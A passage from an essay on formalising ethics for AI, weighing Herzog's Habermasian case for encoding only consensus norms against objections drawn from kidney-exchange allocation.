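One cautious response to all these objections is to formalise ethics only where people already nearly agree. Awad and colleagues suggest that computational ethics might usefully begin with points of normative consensus, and the Andersons limit their programs to areas where ethicists agree.

Christian Herzog (not the Herzog who tested Delphi on animals) gives a political reason for caution. In the IDEA Pod's *What's wrong with formalising ethics for AI?* (2020), he draws on the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michel Foucault to explain what is missing when a machine gathers moral opinions from the internet. Under Habermas's ideal, a moral norm deserves acceptance if everyone it affects could debate it as equals and the better argument alone decided the outcome. Most people can't follow a debate in logic or code, and a company can keep its code secret.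 It can also install a moral rule in a million cars with a single software update, before the public has discussed it. Herzog concludes that formal ethics should mostly be used to carry out norms on which open debate has nearly reached agreement, and that people must be able to reopen the debate. He accepts that it can also help people deliberate.

His worry about power is reasonable, but it applies to informal decisions too. A hospital committee that meets in private is no easier to challenge than a program, and it may be harder if it keeps no record of its reasons. Waiting for consensus isn't always possible either. When a kidney exchange has two equally large plans and can carry out only one, some patients will miss out whether or not the public has agreed on a rule. A consensus can also be wrong, as it was about slavery in many places, so agreement reduces the risk of imposing a view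 on people but doesn't show that the view is right.

It also isn't enough for people to agree on a principle in words. Nearly everyone would accept that a kidney exchange should be fair, but in the four-pair case from the beginning, the first pair's chance of a transplant ranged from zero to one half, depending on the rule. People who agree on fairness might still disagree sharply about which rule to use, and they wouldn't find that out until someone had done the calculation. So to get real agreement, a programme would have to formalise the rival rules first and show patients and donors what each would do.
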